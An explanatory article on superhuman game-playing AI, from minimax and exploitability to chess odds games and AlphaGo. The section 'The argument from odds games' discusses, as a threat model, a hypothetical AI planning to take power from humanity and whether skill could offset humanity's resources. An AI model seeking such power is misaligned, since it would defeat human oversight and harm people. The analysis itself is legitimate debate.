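# Superhuman play in zero-sum games as evidence of what optimisation can achieve

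## Zero-sum games and what counts as superhuman play

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess, Go, checkers and two-player poker are examples. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used such games as test beds since about 1950, partly because the rules are short and nobody can dispute the result. Programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, several forms of poker and Stratego. Some people concerned with the safety of advanced AI take these victories as evidence that human ability is not a natural limit on what optimisation, the search for good outcomes, can achieve. Critics answer that a board game with fixed rules is a poor model of the world. Judging either view requires knowing what "better than humans" means, and it can mean at least three things: beating people in matches, having no weakness that a specially prepared opponent could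 exploit, or playing perfectly.

### Policies and hidden information

Zero-sum scoring gives the winner +1, the loser −1, and both players 0 for a draw. Chess tournaments award 1, 0.5 and 0 instead, but the difference doesn't matter because the two players' scores still add up to a constant. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, since every chip one player wins is a chip the other loses. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) lists poker as non-zero-sum, but it treats poker as a game for several players.

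In a game of perfect information, such as Go, every player sees the whole state of the game. In a game of imperfect information, players cannot see part of it, such as the opponent's cards in poker. Simultaneous moves have the same effect, so rock-paper-scissors is also a game of imperfect information. The only thing a player does not know is the opponent's throw, and which throw wins depends on it.

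A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. In games with hidden information, a situation is the set of all histories that the player cannot tell apart, as defined in *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), which presents a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In poker, this set contains all the deals that agree with the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. A chess policy can safely always choose the same move in a given position, but a poker policy that always bet high on good cards and low on bad ones would reveal how good its cards were, so good poker policies choose some of their moves at random.

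In search, a program examines possible continuations during play before it commits to a move. In self-play, a program trains by playing games against itself or its earlier versions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already combined the two in the 1950s. Both depend on some estimate of value, the result a player can expect from a given position.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

The value of a whole game is a less obvious idea, because what a player can expect depends on what the opponent does. John von Neumann settled the matter for two players in 1928. Let player 1 choose a policy $p$ and player 2 a policy $q$, and write $u(p,q)$ for player 1's expected result. His minimax theorem is then

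$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\, u(p,q) = \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, u(p,q)$$

On the left, player 1 has to announce a policy first, and player 2 picks the reply that is worst for player 1. On the right, player 2 has to go first. Announcing first can never help, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal in a finite zero-sum game if the players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, whoever announced a throw first would always lose, so the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. If players can announce "each throw with probability one third", no reply does better than break even on average. Both sides are then 0, and that common number is the value of the game.

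A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, it coincides with the minimax solution (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, *Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). A player who follows an equilibrium policy therefore gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy in full, so a poker program doesn't need to model its opponent's psychology. If a game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one the player has found, because one player's policy from any equilibrium and the other player's policy from any other also form an equilibrium. The guarantee holds only on average, so a perfect poker player still loses many hands, and it fails with three or more players.

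An equilibrium policy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time only ties on average against someone who always throws rock, while playing paper would win every round. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in two small games of hidden information. They matched a near-equilibrium policy against a badly trained opponent and compared its winnings with what a perfect exploiter would have won. The near-equilibrium policy collected 30% of the possible reward in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker used in research, and 87% in Liar's Dice. The margin by which a program beats people therefore depends partly on their mistakes and on whether the program tries to exploit them, so a smaller margin need not mean weaker play.

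### Exploitability

Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would win against a fixed policy, beyond the value of the game. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Always playing rock yields 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors yields 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so paper is a best response. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

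Published definitions differ in a small way that can mislead. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives each player's policy its own figure, as above. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes a pair of policies and averages what the two players could gain by deviating. If the 40–30–30 player meets a perfect one-third player, the pair scores 0.05 on the second definition, while the 40–30–30 player scores 0.1 on the first for the same play.

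The larger difficulty is computing exploitability. An exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. That is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, with about $10^{160}$, or for Go, with about $10^{170}$. Timbers and colleagues therefore approximate exploitability by freezing the policy and training a second program to beat it. The second program's winnings are a lower bound on the true exploitability, so a successful attack shows that the policy can be exploited by at least that much, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit.

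They tried this on a Go program they had trained using the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess, shogi and Go. The attacker learned to win reliably at every search setting they tested, though the weakness took longer to find when the victim searched more. But the attacker's wins depended on computer scoring. It steered towards nearly full boards where the victim evaluated itself as the winner and passed, whereas human players would have removed the dead stones and given the victim the game. Researchers have since applied the same general idea to KataGo, a far stronger program.

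In chess and Go, exploitability can also fail to distinguish a strong program from a weak one. If a program plays deterministically and errs anywhere along one line of play, an opponent who knows that line can win with it every time. Timbers and colleagues point out that, on the strict definition, a strong chess program with one such flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though everyone would call the first the better player. They propose measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the flaw. This is sensible, but it replaces an absolute measure with one that depends on the attacker's skill.

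### Ratings from matches

Most claims of superhuman play rest on something simpler, namely results against people or against other programs, which the Elo rating converts into a scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, the formula predicts the stronger player's expected score as

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. An expected score of 0.76 does not have to mean 76 wins in 100 games; 52 wins and 48 draws would do as well, which is worth remembering in chess, where strong players draw often.

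Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten, so predictions can be chained. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the formula predicts a score of 0.99 for A against C, even if the two have never met. Ratings far above the human range depend on this chaining, because direct matches carry little information once one side wins nearly everything. It takes a great many games to distinguish a lead of 800 points from a lead of 1,000, because the expected scores are 0.990 and 0.997.

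Elo ratings can also mispredict results when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, if one program always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, each wins all its games against one rival and loses all its games against the other. After a round-robin, the Elo system gives all three the same rating and predicts an even score in every pairing, which is wrong by half a point per game. Real programs are seldom so extreme, but such cycles do occur, and they are not uncommon in games of hidden information. Even without cycles, as Timbers and colleagues stress, match results give only a relative ranking, which can change with the choice of players in the pool.

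In the sense that fits most published claims, a program is superhuman when it is stronger than the best human players in matches under normal conditions. Ratings and match scores measure this strength, but not how exploitable the program is or how far it is from perfect play.

### Perfect play and solved games

A few games have been solved, so we know how far a player is from perfect play. Specialists distinguish three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known but a strategy for achieving it is not. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player must have a winning strategy, but nobody has found it. A game is weakly solved when a strategy is known that achieves the value from the starting position, and strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every position that can arise.

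Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Working backwards from the end of the game, they built a database of the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the start until lines of play reached positions in the database. Such a proof can skip most of the game, because it must consider every move by the opponent but only one good reply by the side aiming for a draw. In the best case, this cuts a tree of $b^d$ positions, with $b$ moves to consider at each turn and a depth of $d$ moves, to about $b^{d/2}$. The forward search for checkers covered roughly $10^{14}$ of the game's approximately $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions.

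Checkers had a superhuman program years before anyone could show that a program played the game perfectly. Schaeffer's group began work on the program, Chinook, in 1989. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who had lost three games in the four decades to 1991. Tinsley fell ill during the 1994 rematch and withdrew. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but the proof came only in 2007, after the team had paused for several years to wait for faster computers.

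Othello may be the next case. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims a weak solution of the standard 8×8 game, which has about $10^{28}$ positions, with the result again a draw. Takizawa picked 2,587 early positions whose results would together settle the game and reduced these to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program, then solved them by examining some $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions on a supercomputer belonging to Preferred Networks, the Japanese company where Takizawa works. Takizawa calls this "just above the criteria for weakly solving", since some positions still take Edax a long time to play out. A single-author computation of this size deserves independent checking, which is possible because the code and raw output are public.

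The checkers and Othello solutions give the same limited guarantee as an equilibrium policy. They are perfect in the sense that the program never loses, but the checkers proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, and Takizawa does not guarantee that the Othello player will take advantage of a blunder.

Go on the standard 19×19 board is far from solved. Exact values are known for very small boards, and in October 2026 *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) added more. Positional superko, a rule common in computer Go, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This makes solving hard because a move's legality depends on all the earlier positions, so a solver can't always reuse a result when it reaches the same position by another route. Kharma and Schintke found a test that takes little computation and shows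 when reuse is safe. Their solver proves the 5×5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, while the previous best took 5.25 hours with six processes on slower hardware. They also give the first values under this rule for 23 other boards of up to 30 points, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules.

The values follow no simple pattern. On 5×5 Black, who moves first, wins the entire board, 25 points, but on 5×6 Black's margin is only 4. Perfect play also depends on the exact rules, including ones that most games never invoke. On 4×7, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler repetition rule of earlier work, but only 12 under positional superko. The difference comes from a White reply that is missing from the published line of best play. If Black answers it by attacking White's large group, White makes a capture that Black needs to retake. The earlier rules let a pass lift the ban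 on an immediate recapture, so Black passes, then retakes and kills the group. Under superko the recapture would repeat an earlier position, and Black has no useful waiting move, so the group lives.

Proofs grow roughly tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that a proof for 6×6 would take about 50 days or more on one of their 192-thread machines, and they regard it as beyond reach without a qualitative advance. At the same rate of growth, a proof for the full 361-point board would be more than 10^100 times larger than one for 6×6, so nobody can say how many points the best Go programs lose per game compared with perfect play.

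### Optimisation power

Match scores, exploitability and solutions all belong to one game at a time. Anyone who wants to compare a chess program with an evolved organism or an engineering firm needs a common unit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from two ingredients: an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a probability distribution that describes what would happen without any optimisation. One then asks how likely it is that this distribution would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved:

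$$\text{optimisation power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good})}$$

An outcome that only 1 in 1,024 random tries would match or beat counts as 10 bits of optimisation. For example, a lock with ten two-way switches has 1,024 settings. If only one setting opens it, opening it counts as 10 bits; if four settings work, it counts as 8. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The measure is logarithmic because the interesting outcomes are so improbable. Randomly shuffling letters, for instance, would take far more than a trillion tries to match a play by Shakespeare.

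The second ingredient, the baseline, is a problem because changing it changes the number of bits. Take a chess position with 32 legal moves, of which one wins. Finding the winning move is worth 5 bits against a baseline that picks moves at random, but only 1 bit against a baseline of club players, half of whom would see it. Yudkowsky is aware of this and prefers the random baseline. He argues that people tend to take what is obvious to a human as their zero point, and so see no progress in machines that are improving from random behaviour towards village-idiot level. The mathematics doesn't force that choice, and a claim that some program has "far more optimisation power than a human" means little without a stated baseline.

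In a game, the baseline also includes the opponent. If the game has no draws, a random mover beats another random mover about half the time, so that win is worth about 1 bit. A random mover would practically never beat a champion, so the same one-point win against a champion is worth an enormous number of bits. A game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, so further strength adds no bits to any single result once a program wins every game against a given opponent. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to stop one coin from landing heads. It can score no more than about 1 bit, whatever it builds to make sure.

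Other readers objected that the measure ignores how much computation a program uses. Two programs that reach the same result score the same, even if one examines $10^{18}$ positions and the other examines a hundred. The measure also doesn't match how difficult people find a task. One reader gave the example of writing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores lower and is much harder. Yudkowsky answers that impressiveness to humans is a separate and more complicated quantity, which has to take account of how humans search. That seems right, but it also means that we can't tell from bits alone whether a given victory should impress anyone.

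He also concedes that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and he offers it as an ideal to reason with. He reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across domains, so the figure does not measure that either. A checkers solver plays its one game perfectly but falls far short of this definition of intelligence.

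## Chess: from Deep Blue to engines that give away a piece

Chess programs have had the same two-part design since Alan Turing proposed it in the early 1950s. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. Plaat traces the design from Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs can't search chess to the end of the game, so their strength depends on how far they look ahead and how well they score the positions they reach.

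### Alpha-beta search

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand. They began with the usual piece values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) and added smaller terms for features such as an exposed king or weak pawns. If White is a knight ahead but has an exposed king, the function might return 3 − 0.6 = +2.4, where positive numbers favour White.

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program examines A first. Reply A1 leads to a position worth +3 and reply A2 to one worth +1. Black will choose A2, so A is worth +1 to White. The program then turns to B and finds that reply B1 leads to −2. It can stop there without looking at reply B2. Black can already hold White to −2, and if B2 is better still for Black, then B is worth even less. With $x$ for the unknown value of B2,

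$$\max\big(\min(3,1),\ \min(-2,x)\big) = 1$$

whatever $x$ is. The program has evaluated three of the four final positions and chosen the same move as a full search would.

The method takes its name from two numbers that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the result White can already secure, here +1, and beta is the result Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a branch once its value can no longer fall between them. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at B2 first and found +9, it would have had to examine B1 too. With the best ordering, a search to an even depth $d$ with $b$ moves at each turn evaluates about $2b^{d/2}$ final positions instead of $b^d$. For 35 moves and a depth of eight, that means about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion. A well-ordered search can therefore look almost twice as far ahead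 in the same time.

### Deep Blue and the last matches on even terms

Deep Blue ran this kind of search on special-purpose chips. The version that played Kasparov in February 1996 examined up to about 100 million positions per second. It won its first game against him but lost the match 4–2. IBM roughly doubled the speed and reworked the evaluation with grandmasters' help, and the new version won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

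The match was a landmark but weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. By the Elo formula, a score of 58% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points, and six games are too few to establish even that. IBM retired the machine after the match.

The next few matches were close. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. But in 2005 the Hydra machine beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading players, 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 a newer Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. That was the last serious match on even terms between a program and a reigning world champion.

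### A small network inside a fast search

Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, continued in Deep Blue's tradition until 2020. Its main rival was Leela Chess Zero, another volunteer project, which follows AlphaZero's design and evaluates positions with a large neural network. The Spectator's *Robot Wars* reports that Leela won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship 52.5–47.5 in April 2020. Later that year, the Stockfish developers added a neural network to version 12. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) credits this change with uncovering many defensive resources that earlier engines had missed.

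Alpha-beta search needs millions of evaluations per second, and a large network is too slow for that, so Stockfish uses a small one. Because a chess move changes the place of only one or two pieces, the program keeps the sums from the network's first layer and adjusts them for those pieces instead of recomputing them. The developers first trained the network to reproduce scores from Stockfish's own searches, so a single quick evaluation included some of what a search would have found. They have since removed the hand-written evaluation.

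It is hard to say exactly how far such engines are ahead of people, because engines earn their ratings against other engines, people earn theirs against other people, and the two groups hardly ever meet in rated games. Each list has its own arbitrary zero, so subtracting one rating from the other has no firm meaning. In January 2025, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* put the best engines above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2,833. If both ratings were on the same scale, the gap of about 770 points would imply that Carlsen draws roughly one game in 40 and loses the rest.

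Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the engine Komodo and now tunes Leela for handicap games, thinks the difference is larger. He told a forum user in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that even a Leela network specialised for handicap games would win every normal game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games. That would imply a gap of well over 1,000 points.

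### Playing without a piece

A handicap makes match scores informative again when one side would otherwise win every game. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without some material or gives the opponent extra moves.

In January 2016 Komodo, then the strongest engine, played four such games against Hikaru Nakamura, the world's top-ranked blitz player. Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Kaufman described the handicaps beforehand in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*. Komodo played one game as Black without its f-pawn, one as White without its f-pawn, and one without a rook while Nakamura played without a knight. In the last game, Nakamura started with three free moves and then moved again. The first three games were draws, and Komodo won the fourth and the match, 2.5–1.5. According to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), Komodo evaluated its first handicap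 at 1.5 pawns, yet by the end of that game it rated its position 0.85 pawns better than Nakamura's.

A whole knight was too large a handicap for engines of that type. In three later matches against grandmasters at knight odds, a newer version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster who beat it, describes in *Knight Slays Dragon* how he locked the pawns together to prevent tactics, then won the last game by checkmate on move 85.

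Leela has since done much better, and the table gives its main results. "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move, and scores list the engine's points first.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3, then 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 10+5 at first, later 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
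| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters, and Caruana was ranked second in the world when he played. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the Navara and Liang scores, and *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the Lenderman score. Most of the other figures come from Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers and has an obvious stake in them, but the games are public on the chess server Lichess.

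Nakamura was talking to an audience as he played, and Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some knight-odds games early, so 13–3 might have been a truer score. Even so, he did better than other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win.

### Learning to play from a lost position

Ordinary engines play odds games badly because they are designed for equilibrium play rather than exploitation. An engine that assumes a perfect opponent has little basis for choosing between moves when it is a knight down, because every move loses.

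To play well at odds, an engine needs a model of its opponent's mistakes. Suppose Leela, playing White, has two losing moves to choose from. After the first, Black has one winning reply, which a strong human finds 40% of the time. After the second, the winning reply is obvious, and the human finds it 95% of the time. Both moves are worth −1 against perfect play. If Leela wins whenever the human misses the winning reply, the first move is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 against this human and the second is worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors.

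Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as though its opponent were weaker. This helped, but the networks had learned from normal games and misjudged positions with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the errors were worst when bishops were missing, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

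The developers next trained networks for the handicap itself. According to Marcogio9, they had the contempt version play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players, then fine-tuned a network on those games so that it could learn which positions lead such an opponent to make mistakes. Results from Navara and Liang, who had almost identical ratings, give a rough measure of the gain. At 3+2, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 against the contempt version, while Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the specialised network. By the Elo formula, these scores put the specialised network more than 400 points above the contempt version, though 16 games are too few for a precise estimate.

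The most visible feature of Leela's play in these games is that it avoids exchanging pieces. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that this helps because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Another forum member called such play trickery that would probably fail against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, because in his tests the specialised networks also far outperformed normal engines when giving odds to programs trained on human games. Since those programs imitate people, the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an opponent with different weaknesses.

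### How much material skill can replace

Leela's results depend heavily on thinking time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the rook-odds games in the table with 59 fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the fast games, most of which allowed 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, Leela's results matched those of a player rated 2,909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, the figure was 2,321. Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to the humans playing better with more time. Leela itself moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem, on two home computers running several games at once.

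From this event and others, he estimates that at classical speed, with hours per game, Leela would be evenly matched at rook odds with a player rated about 2,400, the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. At knight odds, its equal would be a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. The knight-odds estimate is based on few serious games. The longest test was the match with Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473. He won the first two games by steering for closed, symmetrical pawn structures. After the first day, the operators raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and it scored 3–2 in the remaining five games. Kaufman acknowledged that the change in results could be coincidence. If his estimates are right, the very best players should still beat Leela at knight odds when they have hours to think.

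Winning with an extra rook was still hard. In Jerusalem, no human won a game with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's. Some players lost with 90–92%. The winners simplified into endgames, and most of the losers overlooked something in a complicated position.

A queen is close to the most an engine can give up and still beat strong players. By January 2025, playing without its queen, Leela had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players rated above 3,000 in one-minute chess on Lichess, where ratings run far above official ones. But with one extra second per move, the best of these players came out ahead. Blass, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), cautions that one-minute chess is almost a different game, in which moving the mouse quickly matters.

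Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games of a public challenge in which it gave up its queen for a knight and each player had about three minutes. Kaufman then added a second per move. Only Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, achieved a winning score, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. No amount of skill can overcome every handicap, since the rules of chess make it impossible to checkmate with only a king.

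### The argument from odds games

Yudkowsky and others who expect advanced AI to be dangerous have long used chess to make a point about prediction. A novice who plays a champion can be sure of losing without being able to say how, because anyone who could foresee the champion's moves would play as well as the champion. A common reply is that humanity would start with an advantage over an AI, since people own the factories, the power stations and the armies. Odds games are the natural answer, because they show that a large enough advantage in skill can overcome a large disadvantage in resources. Even experts can misjudge how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, as Nakamura did when he expected the step from knight odds to rook odds to help him more than it did.

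The usual objection is that the real world has no fixed rules and no agreed starting material. Nobody can say whether humanity's advantage over some future AI would resemble a knight, a queen or every piece except the king, and the chess results support opposite conclusions in those cases. Leela also learned from a huge number of games under exactly the rules it would face, against imitations of the opponents it would meet. An AI planning to take power would have no such practice. But the lack of rules helps both sides. People could switch a machine off or call for help, which a chess player may not do, and a machine could do things that nobody had thought to guard against.

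The objection seems right about the size of the effect. Odds games refute the claim that the side with more resources must win, but they don't show how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources outside chess. They also show that time to think and simple positions help the weaker player.

### What grandmasters can learn from an engine

People can learn some of what makes a program superhuman. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that game programs succeeded partly by discarding established human strategies, and that their new ideas changed how experts play. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint, 2023), Schut and colleagues tested this directly by looking for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people may not.

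AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for directions in the space of these lists that separate the line of play AlphaZero selected from a worse line in its search. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network improved on new positions after training on examples of it. It was novel if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

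Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved a fresh set of puzzles. All four did better on the second set. With so few players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from familiarity with this type of puzzle. An answer counted as correct when it agreed with AlphaZero, so the experiment measured whether the grandmasters had come to choose its moves, not whether they won more games.

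## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Alpha-beta search made chess programs superhuman, but it works badly in Go, which has far more legal moves and nothing as easy to count as chess pieces. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to them. Black can start on any point, and about 250 points are still open after 110 moves. With 250 choices at each turn, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to a depth of eight would evaluate about 8 billion positions, compared with 3 million in chess.

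Evaluating positions was the harder problem. A chess program can do this fairly well by adding up piece values, but Go stones are all alike, never move and rarely leave the board. A stone's value depends on the stones around it, and sometimes on a fight that starts a hundred moves later. Plaat writes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for scoring a Go position.

In 2006 programmers found a way round this with Monte Carlo tree search. In its original form, the program judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting the wins. Random moves are bad, but equally bad for both sides, so the side with the better position tends to win more often. The method brought programs to strong amateur level, where they stalled. The best of them, Zen and Crazy Stone, could beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. According to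 *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), as late as January 2016 experts expected that a program would need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional.

### Training the two networks

Silver and Hassabis announced in their article that their company, Google DeepMind, had built a much stronger program, AlphaGo. It kept the tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network proposes moves, so the search can skip most of the 250 possibilities. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to reach the end of the game.

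DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate people, using 30 million moves from games between strong players on an internet Go server. The network learned to predict the human move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. A network that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than they are, so DeepMind then had versions of the network play thousands of games against each other. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, made moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. The improved network could beat the best existing Go programs without looking ahead.

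The value network also learned from the self-play games, using positions in them to predict the winner. Its estimates are therefore for games in which both sides play like AlphaGo, and they do not depend on who the opponent actually is.

AlphaGo's improvement from version to version depended on the quality of its training games. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* that DeepMind generated these games with fast players that searched very little, for example for a quarter of a second per move. Better settings made these players 129 to 300 Elo points stronger in four important versions.

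### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Select: starting at the top of the tree, follow the move with the highest score (defined below) at each position, until the path leaves the part of the tree already built.
2. Expand: add the new position to the tree and use the policy network to give each legal move there a probability.
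3. Evaluate: estimate the chance of winning from the new position.
4. Back up: return along the path to the top, adding one visit to each move on it and updating that move's average result.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that did best in the simulations. The score in the first step is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that passed through the move, with 1 for a certain win and 0 for a certain loss. $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

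Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried two moves. Move A has $P = 0.6$, ten visits and an average of 0.50. Move B has $P = 0.1$, one visit and an average of 0.55. The total is 11 visits, so

$$A:\ 0.50 + 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{11}}{11} = 0.68 \qquad B:\ 0.55 + 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{11}}{2} = 0.72$$

and the search tries B next. If that simulation returns a poor 0.35, B's average drops to 0.45 and its score to 0.57, while A's score rises slightly to 0.69. The search goes back to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rule as a balance between exploitation and exploration. In other words, the search spends most of its time on moves that have done well so far, but it keeps checking moves that it has hardly tried and that the policy network considers plausible.

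AlphaGo skips branches that a network trained on games rates as unpromising. This saves far more work than alpha-beta search, which skips only branches that provably can't change its choice of move, but the network's ratings can be wrong. Silver and Hassabis report that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo.

At this time, AlphaGo evaluated positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. Early versions kept the weights on the two fixed throughout the game. Chen and colleagues found that relying more on the value network early in the game and more on playouts late in the game worked better, with roughly equal weights around move 150. The value network evaluated whole-board openings better, while playouts became accurate once few moves remained. As the networks improved, the best settings gave playouts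 less and less weight, and AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor, used no playouts.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other Go programs. Running on a single machine, it won 499 of 500 games. By the Elo formula, that implies a lead of nearly 1,100 points, but the estimate is very rough because it depends on a single loss. AlphaGo also beat these programs when they started with four free moves.

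In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private in London and won 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo won the first game by 2.5 points, and Fan resigned the other four.

Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs up to 9 dan. Experts who studied the games found mistakes in AlphaGo's play. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on the checkers program Chinook, expected AlphaGo to lose to Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9-dan with 18 international titles. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

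DeepMind had five months to improve the program. Part of the gain came from tuning, which Chen and colleagues did with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results of settings already tried to choose which to try next. In two rounds of development before the match, versions with new search settings won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the same version untuned. A version that divided its thinking time better won 66.5% of games against one that spent 30 seconds on every move. Each gain is worth roughly 100 Elo points, but the games were between near-identical programs, so the results may overstate the benefit against a human.

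The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours, followed by three one-minute periods. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth, and Lee won the fourth. Every game ended in resignation.

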